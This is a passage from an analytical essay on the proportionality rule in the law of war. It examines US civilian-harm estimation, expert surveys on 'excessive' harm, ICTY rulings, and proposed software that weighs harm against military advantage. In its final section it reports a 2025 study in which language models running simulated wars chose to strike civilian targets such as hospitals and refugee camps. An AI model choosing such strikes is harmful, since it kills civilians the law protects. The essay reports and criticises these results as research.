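- It leaves out passers-by and passing cars if analysts cannot predict their presence with reasonable certainty. A crowd at a football match does count if the available intelligence could have predicted it.
- It leaves out secondary explosions. If the launcher's own rockets blow up, they could destroy more of the block than the bomb does.
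- It assumes that the weapon will work as designed, so it doesn't allow for a guidance failure that sends the bomb into the block.
- It requires no estimate for tank guns, machine guns and many aircraft guns, although the law still applies to them.

The instruction also calls estimates "perishable", and analysts must warn the commander if they have no imagery less than 90 days old. Many people can move into or out of a district in 90 days of war.

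The most serious omission may be misidentification, because the procedure begins with a target that somebody has already identified. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If the "launcher" is really a water truck, the analyst can leave the driver out of the civilian count even with a perfect prediction of the blast.

The formula also omits many deaths that happen later. In an article on whether autonomous weapons can comply with proportionality, Zając (2023) imagines a strike on a bridge that also damages a power plant. The city loses electricity for several days, and people die of treatable illnesses because their phones are dead and they can't call an ambulance. Zając argues that attackers are morally required to count these deaths. The US procedure covers floods and toxic releases, but its formula has no entry for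 people who die because a strike cut off their water or power. The 2015 edition rates a strike "low" if it threatens a civilian power line and nothing else of concern is nearby.

Zając suggests that military staff could give an autonomous weapon a database of essential infrastructure and restrict attacks near those sites. This would help the weapon avoid a known pumping station, but would not help it estimate how many people would fall ill if the station stopped working.

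### How accurate the estimates are

There is little public evidence on the accuracy of pre-attack estimates of civilian harm. The Department of Defense describes a study, ordered in December 2017, of civilian casualties from US air and artillery strikes between 2015 and 2017 in the Central Command and Africa Command regions. Its tasks included examining the accuracy of casualty reports and finding better ways to verify them. Checking predictions requires such work, but it also requires knowing how many deaths analysts had predicted, which a verified death toll does not show.

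Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting in Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon never compares anticipated deaths with actual deaths, because it stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. Larry Lewis, an author of a 2010 civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, said that predicted and actual harm differ. Neither gave an error rate. Garlasco also said that the estimates he worked with in 2003 used old census figures. Unlike an occasional stray bomb, an outdated census can bias the estimates for a whole city in the same direction.

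A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how wrong an estimate of civilian harm can be. US forces bombed a building to kill two Islamic State snipers on its second floor. The bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike didn't know that civilians were inside. The investigating general concluded that the officer would not have approved it if he had known. This was one exceptionally deadly strike, so it cannot show how often estimates fail.

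The Pentagon spokesman said it was generally not practical to measure how well a particular estimation tool reduces civilian casualties, because many other things affect them. Lewis strongly disagreed. The spokesman has a point about measuring a tool's effect on casualties, since that requires knowing what would have happened without the tool. Checking the accuracy of its predictions is easier, because analysts only have to compare them with the results.

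### Automating the estimate and checking it

Zając divides a proportionality judgement into estimating the harm, assessing the military advantage and deciding whether the harm is excessive. He thinks software could estimate the harm at least as well as human analysts, because that task is "physics, not ethics". In his view, a person could then use the estimate to make the rest of the judgement. He notes that even sceptics of autonomous weapons accept that machines can make a basic estimate.

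US practice supports him on the calculation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction describes the method as simple and repeatable, and US forces already use software for it. Students at the Joint Targeting School have 90 minutes for their practical exam if they use an electronic worksheet and 105 if they use a calculator. But their one-hour lesson on automated estimation comes after the exams, so an analyst can qualify without being tested on it.

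Physical models can predict how a bomb will damage a wall, but not whether a family is home. Garlasco worked with a university on using mobile phone data to show when people were in an area. This data could be much better than an old census, but a program might mistake a district with no phone signal for an empty one.

An autonomous drone also has to deal with a launcher that moves after the analyst has finished. The US instruction's method for moving targets could help. The analyst draws a hazard area around each civilian building along the target's likely route, instead of around the target itself. A drone could carry this map and hold fire while the launcher was inside any marked area. The drone wouldn't need to count people, but someone would have to know which buildings to mark.

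Estimating harm is also the easiest part of the judgement to check, because the strike produces a result to compare with the prediction. A decision that four deaths would be excessive cannot be checked this way. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. In 100 strikes like the one on the half-deserted district, about 30 should occur when ten people are at home, killing about 300 people in total. A single strike that kills ten does not show that the forecast was wrong.

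Better calibrated estimates of civilian harm could help attackers as well as civilians. Another Defense Daily article quotes the argument that calibration would fix estimates that are too low and give commanders more freedom to act when estimates are too high.

A cap on estimated deaths makes calibration harder to check. Suppose strikes on two blocks would each kill six people, but the analyst estimates four deaths at one and eight at the other. The estimates are right on average. With a cap of five, only the first strike goes ahead without referral, and it kills two more people than estimated. If commanders refuse the referred strikes, an auditor who looks only at completed attacks will conclude that the method underestimates deaths, even though its errors were balanced before the cap was applied.

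### When nobody counts the dead

Incomplete casualty records can make low estimates look accurate and lead engineers to lower estimates that were already accurate. Suppose 100 strikes kill 300 people, as predicted, but investigators record only 180 deaths. The predictions now look 67% too high. If engineers scale them down to fit the records, or train a program on those records, the new estimates will match the records but be 40% too low. A strike that should have an estimate of 8 deaths would get 4.8 and pass a cap of five.

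The United States has recently cut back work that could improve estimates of civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a civilian protection programme in 2025. The programme's strategy had called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, which would have improved the estimates made before a strike. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre went from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. It also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant may help the remaining staff read reports faster, but it cannot recover information about deaths that were never recorded.

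Officials told Turse that the remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as the February 2026 US attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the programme may be partly restored.

The Pentagon still publishes an annual count of civilians killed in U.S. military operations. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the 2025 figure excludes deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, adds that the military has not accounted for dozens of that year's victims. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance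 Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026), the Pentagon nevertheless praised its "strong record of compliance with the law of war" in its report to Congress.

To calibrate the estimates, analysts need to match each civilian death to a strike and to the prediction made before it, so even a complete annual total of deaths would not be enough. They also need investigators to visit the sites of a random sample of strikes, including strikes that were expected to kill no civilians, where investigators would otherwise have little reason to look for civilian dead.

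## What counts as excessive harm, and how consistently people judge it

Even if investigators did all this work and the analyst knew that the strike on the launcher would kill exactly four residents, the commander would still have to decide whether four deaths are excessive. No treaty, including Additional Protocol I, contains a table of acceptable losses.

### Two quantities without a common unit

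Lawfare, a website on national security law, writes the proportionality rule as an inequality:

*expected civilian harm ≤ concrete and direct military advantage anticipated*

The formula has deaths, injuries and wrecked homes on the left, and rockets not fired, ground gained or time won for a retreat on the right. These have no common unit, so nobody can calculate whether four deaths are more or less than one launcher.

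The inequality may also be stricter than the law. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, from the US advocacy group JINSA, argues that "excessive" suggests a significant imbalance, so an attack could be lawful even if the harm slightly outweighed the advantage. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli law professor, instead proposes allowing an attack only if the advantage significantly outweighs the harm. His proposal is among the replies printed in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, a Hebrew research report by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019).

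Kremnitzer also recommends expressing the advantage in lives saved wherever possible. This works fairly well for a launcher about to kill 20 townspeople, because the commander can compare 20 deaths with four. It works badly for a bridge or a headquarters, whose destruction saves lives only through a long chain of later events. Even when both harm and advantage are measured in lives, the commander would have to decide whether to count her own soldiers' lives equally with those of enemy civilians.

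The advantage also depends on the rest of the operation. Destroying the launcher is worth more if friendly troops are about to cross open ground within its range, and much less an hour later if the launcher has fired all its rockets. The person attacked matters too. In an example from New Hampshire Public Radio (2023), killing an al-Qaida member who is planning an attack might justify one or two civilian deaths, while killing Osama bin Laden might justify more.

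The ratio of civilians to fighters killed cannot show whether civilian harm was excessive. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) quotes an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, who in December 2023 called two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter a "tremendously positive" ratio. But the Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don't* (2026) points out that the law applies to each attack, so a ratio for a whole campaign cannot settle the question. A ratio for a single attack would not settle it either, because, like a casualty estimate, it is the same whether the launcher is ready to fire or beyond repair.

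### What a consistent judge needs

A judge can be consistent without a common unit. She only has to rank targets by military advantage and set a maximum acceptable civilian harm for each. Write *H(a)* for the most harm she would accept for an advantage *a*. Her limits must then satisfy one condition:

*If advantage b is at least as great as advantage a, then H(b) is at least as great as H(a).*

The limit on acceptable harm must not fall as the military advantage grows. Someone who would accept six deaths to destroy an idle launcher but only three to destroy one about to fire on a town has made a mistake, and an auditor can identify it without knowing the right limit for either strike.

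The trouble is how many sets of limits meet the condition. All three of these invented judges do:

| Target | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken launcher with no rockets | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Working launcher in storage | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Launcher about to fire on the town | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| Headquarters directing the invasion | 200 | 50 | 400 |

If striking the launcher just before it fires will kill four people, Judge A forbids the strike and the other judges allow it. But Judge A would accept four times as many deaths as Judge B to destroy the headquarters, so she isn't the strictest in every case.

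Multiplying all of a judge's limits by ten leaves them exactly as consistent as before, so an auditor can't use a consistency test to detect limits that are far too high. Averaging the three judges' limits also gives a consistent set, but that set isn't clearly more correct than any of the originals. The condition doesn't apply when a judge can't rank two targets, such as a radar station and a fuel depot.

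### The review of NATO's bombing

A committee working for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the tribunal that tried the Sarajevo shelling, faced this problem after NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. It estimated that about 500 civilians died in the campaign, which used 23,614 bombs and missiles.

The committee could describe the extreme cases. It is unlawful to bomb a refugee camp merely because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing a nearby field does not make it unlawful to bomb an ammunition dump. For cases between these extremes, the committee listed questions it considered unresolved, including what relative values to give lives and military gains, what to count in the totals, and how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces.

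Another open question was whether to judge attacks singly or together. In an earlier case, *Kupreškić*, the tribunal's judges had suggested that a series of attacks, each in a legal grey area, might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect. The committee replied that lawful attacks do not add up to a crime merely because there are many of them. So if a commander orders ten borderline strikes that each kill four people, neither she nor her critics can assume that the 40 deaths will be judged together.

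One of the incidents that the committee found most problematic shows how quickly the comparison can change. A NATO crew aimed a bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge and hit a passenger train. According to General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, the train came into view less than a second before impact. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and the bomb hit it again. At least ten people died. On Clark's account, the crew expected no train when they released the first bomb. By the second, they knew that there was a damaged train on the bridge. The bridge was worth as much as before, but the expected harm had risen. (A technical report by Ekkehard Wenz disputed how little time the crew had to react.)

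The committee proposed that judges adopt the values of a "reasonable military commander". It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh lives against military gains in the same way. It expected commanders with different training and experience to disagree in close cases but agree in many clear ones.

The committee recommended no criminal investigation, and according to Amnesty International the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted this in June 2000. The committee had relied only on documents and had not travelled to Yugoslavia. The World Socialist Web Site (2000) quotes its conclusion that in every case either the law was "not sufficiently clear" or an investigation was unlikely to find enough evidence. The review therefore gave later judges no decided case showing what harm counts as excessive.

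### Asking officers and academics

The committee had only guessed how much commanders and lawyers would disagree. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) measured disagreement with an experiment that Statman and colleagues had described in their Hebrew report. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public.

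All participants read about two possible attacks by a country defending itself against an unjustified invasion. One target was the enemy's main headquarters, whose destruction would have considerable strategic value. The other was a small air base, one of three, with tactical value. Both were near densely populated areas, and the chance to attack would probably be gone the next day. The researchers told participants that the country could not gain the same advantage in a less harmful way.

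Participants first said whether each target was legitimate, leaving civilian harm aside. Those who judged a target legitimate could then accept no civilian deaths, accept almost any number, name a maximum, or say they had no reasoned answer. Some participants read that about 30 civilians would die, which tested whether an irrelevant number would influence their limits.

These are the maximum numbers of civilian deaths given by those who named one:

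| | Academics | Officers | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 125 | 50 | 47.5 |
| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 50 to 500 | 30 to 200 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 15 to 100 | 20 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

Almost all officers (97.4%) and most academics (91.1%) agreed that the headquarters was a legitimate target. They disagreed about how many expected deaths should stop an attack on it. Among officers who named a number, at least a quarter would have called off the attack if they expected 31 deaths, while at least a quarter would have gone ahead with 200. A few very large answers raised the officers' mean to 11,448.

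The academics' median for the headquarters was two and a half times the officers', although the committee's remark about human rights lawyers might suggest that academics would be more cautious. Neither the academics' field nor the officers' combat experience made any real difference, but nationality did. American academics and officers gave higher numbers than their foreign counterparts and disagreed more among themselves, and Israeli officers were less permissive than American ones.

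As a modest test of agreement, Statman and colleagues suggested that the middle half of a group's answers should span no more than the group's median. No group passed for either target. Non-American academics came closest, with a span 1.15 times the median for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest, at 5.43 times. The researchers think the Americans' higher answers partly explain their wider spread, because people become less sensitive to differences as quantities grow. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* describes a similar effect, which Slovic and Cohen call psychic numbing.

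The experts did better on the condition that limits should not fall as advantage rises. On average, academics and officers each accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while the public's answers showed no reliable difference. The officers' two medians are equal, but the researchers compared each person's own answers. Some individuals may still have got the order wrong, since these results are averages. The experts' answers roughly follow the pattern of Judges A, B and C, whose limits rise with the advantage but at very different levels.

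The evidence of bias was weaker. Academics' answers depended somewhat on which target they read about first, but the effect was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. Officers' answers showed no clear effect of the order of the targets, the suggested figure of 30, or whether the attack was set in the past or the future.

### What the disagreement may be about

The experiment does not show that the experts' values differ this much. Kremnitzer attributes the spread to the vagueness of the rule, conflicting moral intuitions, and different estimates of the military advantage. The different estimates could explain much of it. According to the description, nobody could predict exactly how destroying the headquarters would affect the war. An officer who expected the invasion to collapse might accept 500 deaths, and one who expected a deputy to take over by morning might accept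 50, even if both would set the same limit for the same advantage.

Janina Dill defended sparse scenarios in an earlier dispute over her own survey. Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen had objected that its scenarios lacked context and that it asked lay people about military decisions. In Just Security's *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*, Dill replied that more detailed scenarios would partly measure how people interpreted the added details. She also argued that once a commander has considered all the context, somebody still has to weigh lives against military gain, which isn't a technical military question. She is right about that, but people can still imagine details that a scenario leaves out. A better test would give everyone the same military advantage to weigh, for example that the attack would shorten the war by a week.

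The numbers also come from a minority of the participants, since only 66 academics and 99 officers named a maximum for the headquarters. Leaving out those who accepted no deaths, or almost any number, probably makes the disagreement look smaller than it was. Each person judged each target only once, so the experiment cannot show whether an officer who answered 50 would give the same answer a month later.

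Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar who replied to the Hebrew report, thinks the rule is deliberately vague and was never meant to provide what the researchers were looking for. In his view, it protects civilians mainly by requiring precautions before an attack and an investigation afterwards. He observes that international courts have never convicted anyone solely because the number of civilian casualties was excessive. In the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. But a commander can take every precaution and still expect four deaths, and the duties Cohen describes do not determine whether she should attack.

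Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan conclude more narrowly that experts can reliably recognise extreme cases, and that the treaty's drafters may have wanted "excessive" to cover only those. At least three-quarters of the officers who named a number would have allowed an attack on the headquarters with 20 expected deaths, and at least three-quarters would have refused one with 300. Most of the cases in which a commander would want advice fall between those figures.

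The findings have not yet been independently replicated. Some of the researchers returned to them in *In Bello Proportionality*, where they doubt that experts who disagree so widely can offer practical guidance and turn to virtue ethics instead. Two newer experiments test language models, but neither measures what a model would consider excessive in an attack on a lawful target. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) varied forecasts of civilian victims and four other factors, but asked 20 models whether to launch a war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counted how often models chose purely civilian targets.

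### The 200-metre margin

The best-known attempt to judge attacks by a number concerned distinction, not excessive harm. In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and other towns held by Croatian Serbs. The ICTY's trial judges had to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets in the towns or at the towns themselves. They accepted that a shell landing within 200 metres of a military target could have been aimed at it. They treated shells that landed farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack on civilians, and in 2011 they convicted Gotovina.

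The appeals judges rejected the margin in 2012 because the trial judges had not tied it to any evidence. They acquitted Gotovina by three votes to two.

The 200 metres helped the trial judges infer what the gunners were aiming at, but could not help them judge whether the harm was excessive. A shell that hits an army headquarters squarely may still kill an excessive number of people next door. A shell that lands 300 metres away may have been aimed at the headquarters and missed by accident.

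The appeal is consistent with courts using numerical standards. The trial judges erred by applying one unexplained margin to different weapons and distances. Engineers can fire the same type of gun over the same distance, measure how widely the shells scatter, and give judges a margin for that gun at that range. They cannot set a limit on civilian deaths this way, because no measurement can determine how many residents' deaths would be justified by destroying a launcher.

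The trial judges also found that it was disproportionate to shell places where the Serb leader Milan Martić was thought to be, because the chance of hitting him was small and the danger to civilians was significant. This finding used no numbers, but the appeals judges objected to it too. They said it lacked a concrete assessment of the military advantage, and that the trial judges had made no findings about the resulting casualties or damage. A court that condemns an attack as excessive has to explain both the military advantage and the civilian harm, whether or not it puts figures on them.

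### Copying people or choosing a rule

A critic of autonomous weapons could argue that the experiment gives engineers no correct answer to copy. A program trained on American officers' decisions would probably accept more deaths than one trained on Israeli officers' decisions, and a program that predicted the average perfectly would reproduce a number that many officers reject. Statman and colleagues treat agreement as necessary for reliable judgement but not sufficient, because experts can agree on a mistake. Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped that the experts would reveal the factor for converting military value into permitted deaths, but he concluded in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

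This objection is strong against the claim that a program has learned the right exchange rate, but weaker against a program that is only required to act lawfully. Reasonable commanders may differ, so a program could comply with the law without finding a uniquely correct limit. It would have to avoid any attack that no reasonable commander would order.

Disagreement between people can also be a reason to write the limit down. If an attack on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians, whether they live may depend on whether the officer on duty sets the limit at 30 deaths or 200. An explicit rule gives the same answer whoever is on duty, and outsiders can criticise the limit before anyone dies. In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, Winter goes further and proposes building on Jeremy Bentham's methods for comparing pleasures and pains. He also sees a chance for states to hold autonomous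 weapons to stricter standards than the law now requires.

Lawfare reports that humanitarians distrust such standards because they do not want to declare any level of civilian killing acceptable in advance. But without a stated number, civilians are still killed, under limits that each commander sets privately. Opinio Juris' *So How Do We Assess Proportionality?* (2015) makes a similar point about outside scrutiny, that someone must be asked to draw lines unless everyone defers to commanders.

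The more serious danger is a limit set too high. If an army fixed its limit for the headquarters at 200, every officer who would have stopped at 30 or 50 would be required, or at least officially permitted, to follow the more permissive standard. Setting it at 30 would protect more civilians and still be acceptable to most of the officers who named a number. However, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan warn that calling off permissible attacks can leave an army's own civilians exposed, and suggest that a policy of refusing doubtful attacks may suit only wars that do not threaten a country's existence.

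An explicit rule is therefore an improvement only if the people who write it can defend the level they chose, and the experiment doesn't show which level is right. The rule also standardises only how many deaths are acceptable for a given military advantage, not how officers assess that advantage. Under Judge B's limits, an officer may accept five deaths to destroy a launcher in storage and ten to destroy one that is about to fire. If she expects eight deaths and wants to strike a stored launcher, she can bring the strike within the limits by reporting that the launcher is about to fire.

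## Programs that weigh civilian harm against military advantage

Software that applied Judge B's limits would not stop that officer, because somebody still has to tell the program what the launcher is doing. Engineers have written the comparison of civilian harm with military advantage as a lookup table and as a formula with a fixed ratio. Armed forces are also taking an interest in language models, which contain no explicit limit.

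### The ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticists Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, presented a program they called an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine's speed within safe limits. The program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out, and it can change the attack or block it. The US Army Research Office funded the work.

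The governor runs only while somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. It handles a proposed attack in four stages:

1. It turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The drone's recognition system also gives its certainty about each target, and the attack stops here if the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission.
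2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If no order requires the attack, the drone does not fire, so the program has no category for attacks that are merely permitted.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with acceptable damage.

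A table determines what counts as acceptable in the last stage. It combines five levels of military necessity with four levels of collateral damage (none, low, medium and high). "Military necessity" here means the target's priority, and it plays the role that military advantage plays in the proportionality rule.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage permitted |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
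| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Permitted damage never falls as necessity rises, so the table meets the consistency condition that Judges A, B and C met. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe the values as purely hypothetical. Levels 3 and 4 have the same effect. Level 5 permits every category of damage, so the table sets no upper limit for the most important targets, although the proportionality rule does not exempt them.

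### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan tested the governor on a simulated drone. They programmed the drone to propose attacking every enemy target it recognised, so that the governor would have proposals to block.

In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where it may attack. The governor classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocks the attack without consulting the table, so it would do the same if the soldiers included the enemy's commander-in-chief. The prohibition's written description covers attacks on cultural property, but whoever wrote its logical form broadened it to cover any target near a landmark. Somebody also had to decide that a cemetery counts as a landmark and how close a target must be for the prohibition to apply.

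In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The governor rejects every release position that would damage the hospital, because damaging it is prohibited. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy isn't important enough to justify that. It then finds a position from which a GBU-12 would damage neither building but may kill the people in the taxi, and the attack goes ahead.

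The program itself only worked out where to release the bomb. People had already decided where the drone could attack, that it must attack convoys, how important this convoy was, and how much damage its importance justified. They had also supplied hypothetical blast radii for the weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan assume that the drone can tell fighters from civilians and measure its own uncertainty, which they call a major assumption. Their simulations therefore do not test whether the drone might mistake a line of farm trucks for a convoy.

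Their account of the convoy scenario is inconsistent about the mission's necessity, the number that matters most. They first call it "relatively low" and set it at level 2, but later call it "moderate", which suggests level 3 on a scale of five. The difference doesn't affect the result for the taxi, since both levels permit low damage. But suppose every usable release position would also damage a corner of the apartment building, and the program classes this as medium damage. The governor would then block the attack at level 2 and permit it at level 3, even though the convoy, the bomb and the people in the building were the same. At level 1, it would block the attack because of the danger to the taxi alone.

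Changing the governor's stored law of war requires special permission from two people, but the number for military necessity is just one of the inputs to a mission. An officer who can raise a target's priority by one level doesn't need to change the law to get a strike approved.

### The search for the least harmful attack

The search in the last stage starts with the most effective weapon. It tries every release position that would destroy the target and keeps the one with the least "carnage". If the table permits that much damage, the search ends. Otherwise, the program considers a less effective weapon.

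In the simulation's data, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and endangers civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and endangers civilians within 20 feet. Once the bomb passed the program's test, the program did not evaluate the missiles, which might have spared the people in the taxi. If the missiles' chances are independent, firing all four would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of destroying the convoy. A commander might still reasonably choose the bomb, but the program never compares the two options. Article 57 requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons as well as aim points, so the program should evaluate every weapon before selecting one.

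Arkin, Ulam and Duncan present this search as an application of Walzer's double intention. The search meets part of Walzer's demand, because it reduces harm among the positions it considers. If a missile from the east would destroy the launcher and leave the apartment block standing, the governor would choose that approach for the silence drone, however strongly the drone's reward favoured collapsing the building.

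But the governor does not check whether civilian harm is the means by which an attack is supposed to work. If the terror commander selects the launcher because families live beside it and gives it a high necessity level, the program does not represent his reason. Because the governor minimises harm, it will force him to use an approach that spares the families if there is one, but it will approve his attack if there isn't.

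The program also deals oddly with Walzer's other demand, that attackers accept danger to themselves to protect civilians. Its measure of carnage combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, and somebody has to choose how much each counts. If a friendly soldier counts as much as a civilian, the search will move danger from one soldier to one civilian as readily as in the other direction, whereas Walzer expected soldiers such as Frank Richards to take on more danger to spare civilians.

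### A formula with a fixed ratio

A table with four categories of damage is crude, since one death and several may both count as "low". In 2022 Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, proposed giving harm and advantage numerical scores instead. An attack passes their proportionality test if:

*expected civilian harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p*

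They do not give *p* a value, and choosing one would not be enough to fix the limit, because doubling every advantage score has the same effect as doubling *p*. The formula also requires permitted harm to rise in proportion to advantage, but designers can still match different judges' limits by choosing the scores. Judge B accepted 5 deaths for a launcher in storage, 10 for one about to fire and 50 for the headquarters. Scoring these targets at 1, 2 and 10 and setting *p* at 5 reproduces her limits exactly. Suitable scores could also reproduce Judge C's much higher limits, so designers make most of the value judgement when they choose the scores.

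Kwik and colleagues suggest that a program could learn to score new outcomes from a large set of possible outcomes scored by human annotators. They divide the system into a "cognitive" part, which predicts and scores outcomes and may use neural networks, and a "reasoning" part, which applies the legal tests as explicit rules. They justify this split by arguing that the law requires an explanation of how the legal tests were applied, whereas commanders themselves assess harm and advantage qualitatively and subjectively.

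Outsiders can find mistakes in explicit rules before anyone builds a weapon. Several of these rules need correcting, including the one for choosing between targets that offer a similar military advantage. As printed, it selects the first target if the advantages are similar and attacking the first would cause less civilian harm, and otherwise selects the second. Suppose the first is a working launcher in an empty field and the second is a broken one beside a school. Their advantages are not similar, so the rule selects the broken launcher.

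The rule for minimising harm selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. This is sensible for comparing two ways of hitting the same launcher, because the ratio accounts for a small warhead's lower chance of success. But the rule compares all available attacks, including those on different targets. Suppose striking the headquarters would kill ten people for an advantage of 100, and striking the launcher would kill two for an advantage of 10. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.2, so the rule selects the headquarters, even though striking it would kill five times as many people.

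Requiring an attack to pass every test causes another problem. Suppose the drone could also destroy an empty shed, which would harm nobody and achieve almost nothing. The shed's ratio of harm to advantage is zero, so it is the only option that passes the minimisation test, but it fails a separate test for the minimum advantage the commander wants. No option is left, and the drone does nothing about a launcher that is about to fire on a town. Engineers could avoid this by first removing the options that offer too little advantage, then minimising harm among the ways of attacking each remaining target.

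### Revising the formula

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, gave each legal test its own module. A commander could delegate only the minimisation of harm to a drone, for example, or use the proportionality module as an adviser. They also replaced the harm score with a score for civilian welfare, which falls as harm rises. Their printed proportionality test is:

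*military advantage ≤ p × civilian welfare*

This reverses the effect of military advantage. With *p* at 1 and civilian welfare at 5, an attack with an advantage of 2 passes and one with an advantage of 10 fails, although both do the same harm. If welfare is one divided by harm, the 2022 test should instead become:

*military advantage × civilian welfare ≥ 1 ÷ p*

The paper's own minimisation test uses this product, so the reversal is probably a slip. The revised rule for choosing between targets has a smaller fault. It applies only when two advantages are equal, whereas the earlier version required them only to be similar. Advantages scored at 10.0 and 10.1 would not count as equal, so the rule would hardly ever apply.

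The new model can handle uncertainty, which the logical formulas for double effect could not, by multiplying the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The verdict then depends heavily on how deaths are converted into scores. Engineers might score welfare as 1 ÷ (1 + deaths), which avoids dividing by zero. For the half-deserted apartment block, with its 30% chance of ten deaths, the expected score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/11, or about 0.73. A strike that is certain to kill one person scores only 0.5. The program would rate a strike that kills three people on average as better for civilians than a strike that kills one. A score that drops by the same amount for each death would prevent this.

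Zurek and colleagues call scoring each outcome for harm and advantage the key technical and moral challenge, harder than the reasoning and balancing. Everyone agrees that five civilian deaths are better than ten, but it is less clear whether a health worker's death is worse than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying an occupied hotel. They add that equally reasonable commanders might disagree about attacking either building if the enemy's high command were meeting inside.

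A related paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), presents a formal model and an experimental verification. Such experiments can show that the modules work as designed, but they cannot check an advantage score. Testers can establish that a strike destroyed the launcher, but they cannot measure whether that was worth 10 points or 20.

### Language models in simulated wars

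A commander can describe the launcher, the apartment block and the town to a language model in ordinary English, without a table or a score, and ask for a recommendation. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), developers are already building, testing or selling language-model agents that combine battlefield data and help manage operations.

In October 2025 *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose targets. Each simulation put one model in charge of six fictional nations in a crisis. On each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30, which ran from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each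 model played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions: the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with any such strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Six nations each took three actions on each of 14 turns, which makes 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2% of the time. That rate is still alarming because the targets included hospitals. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. How often the models struck civilian targets varied little by region.

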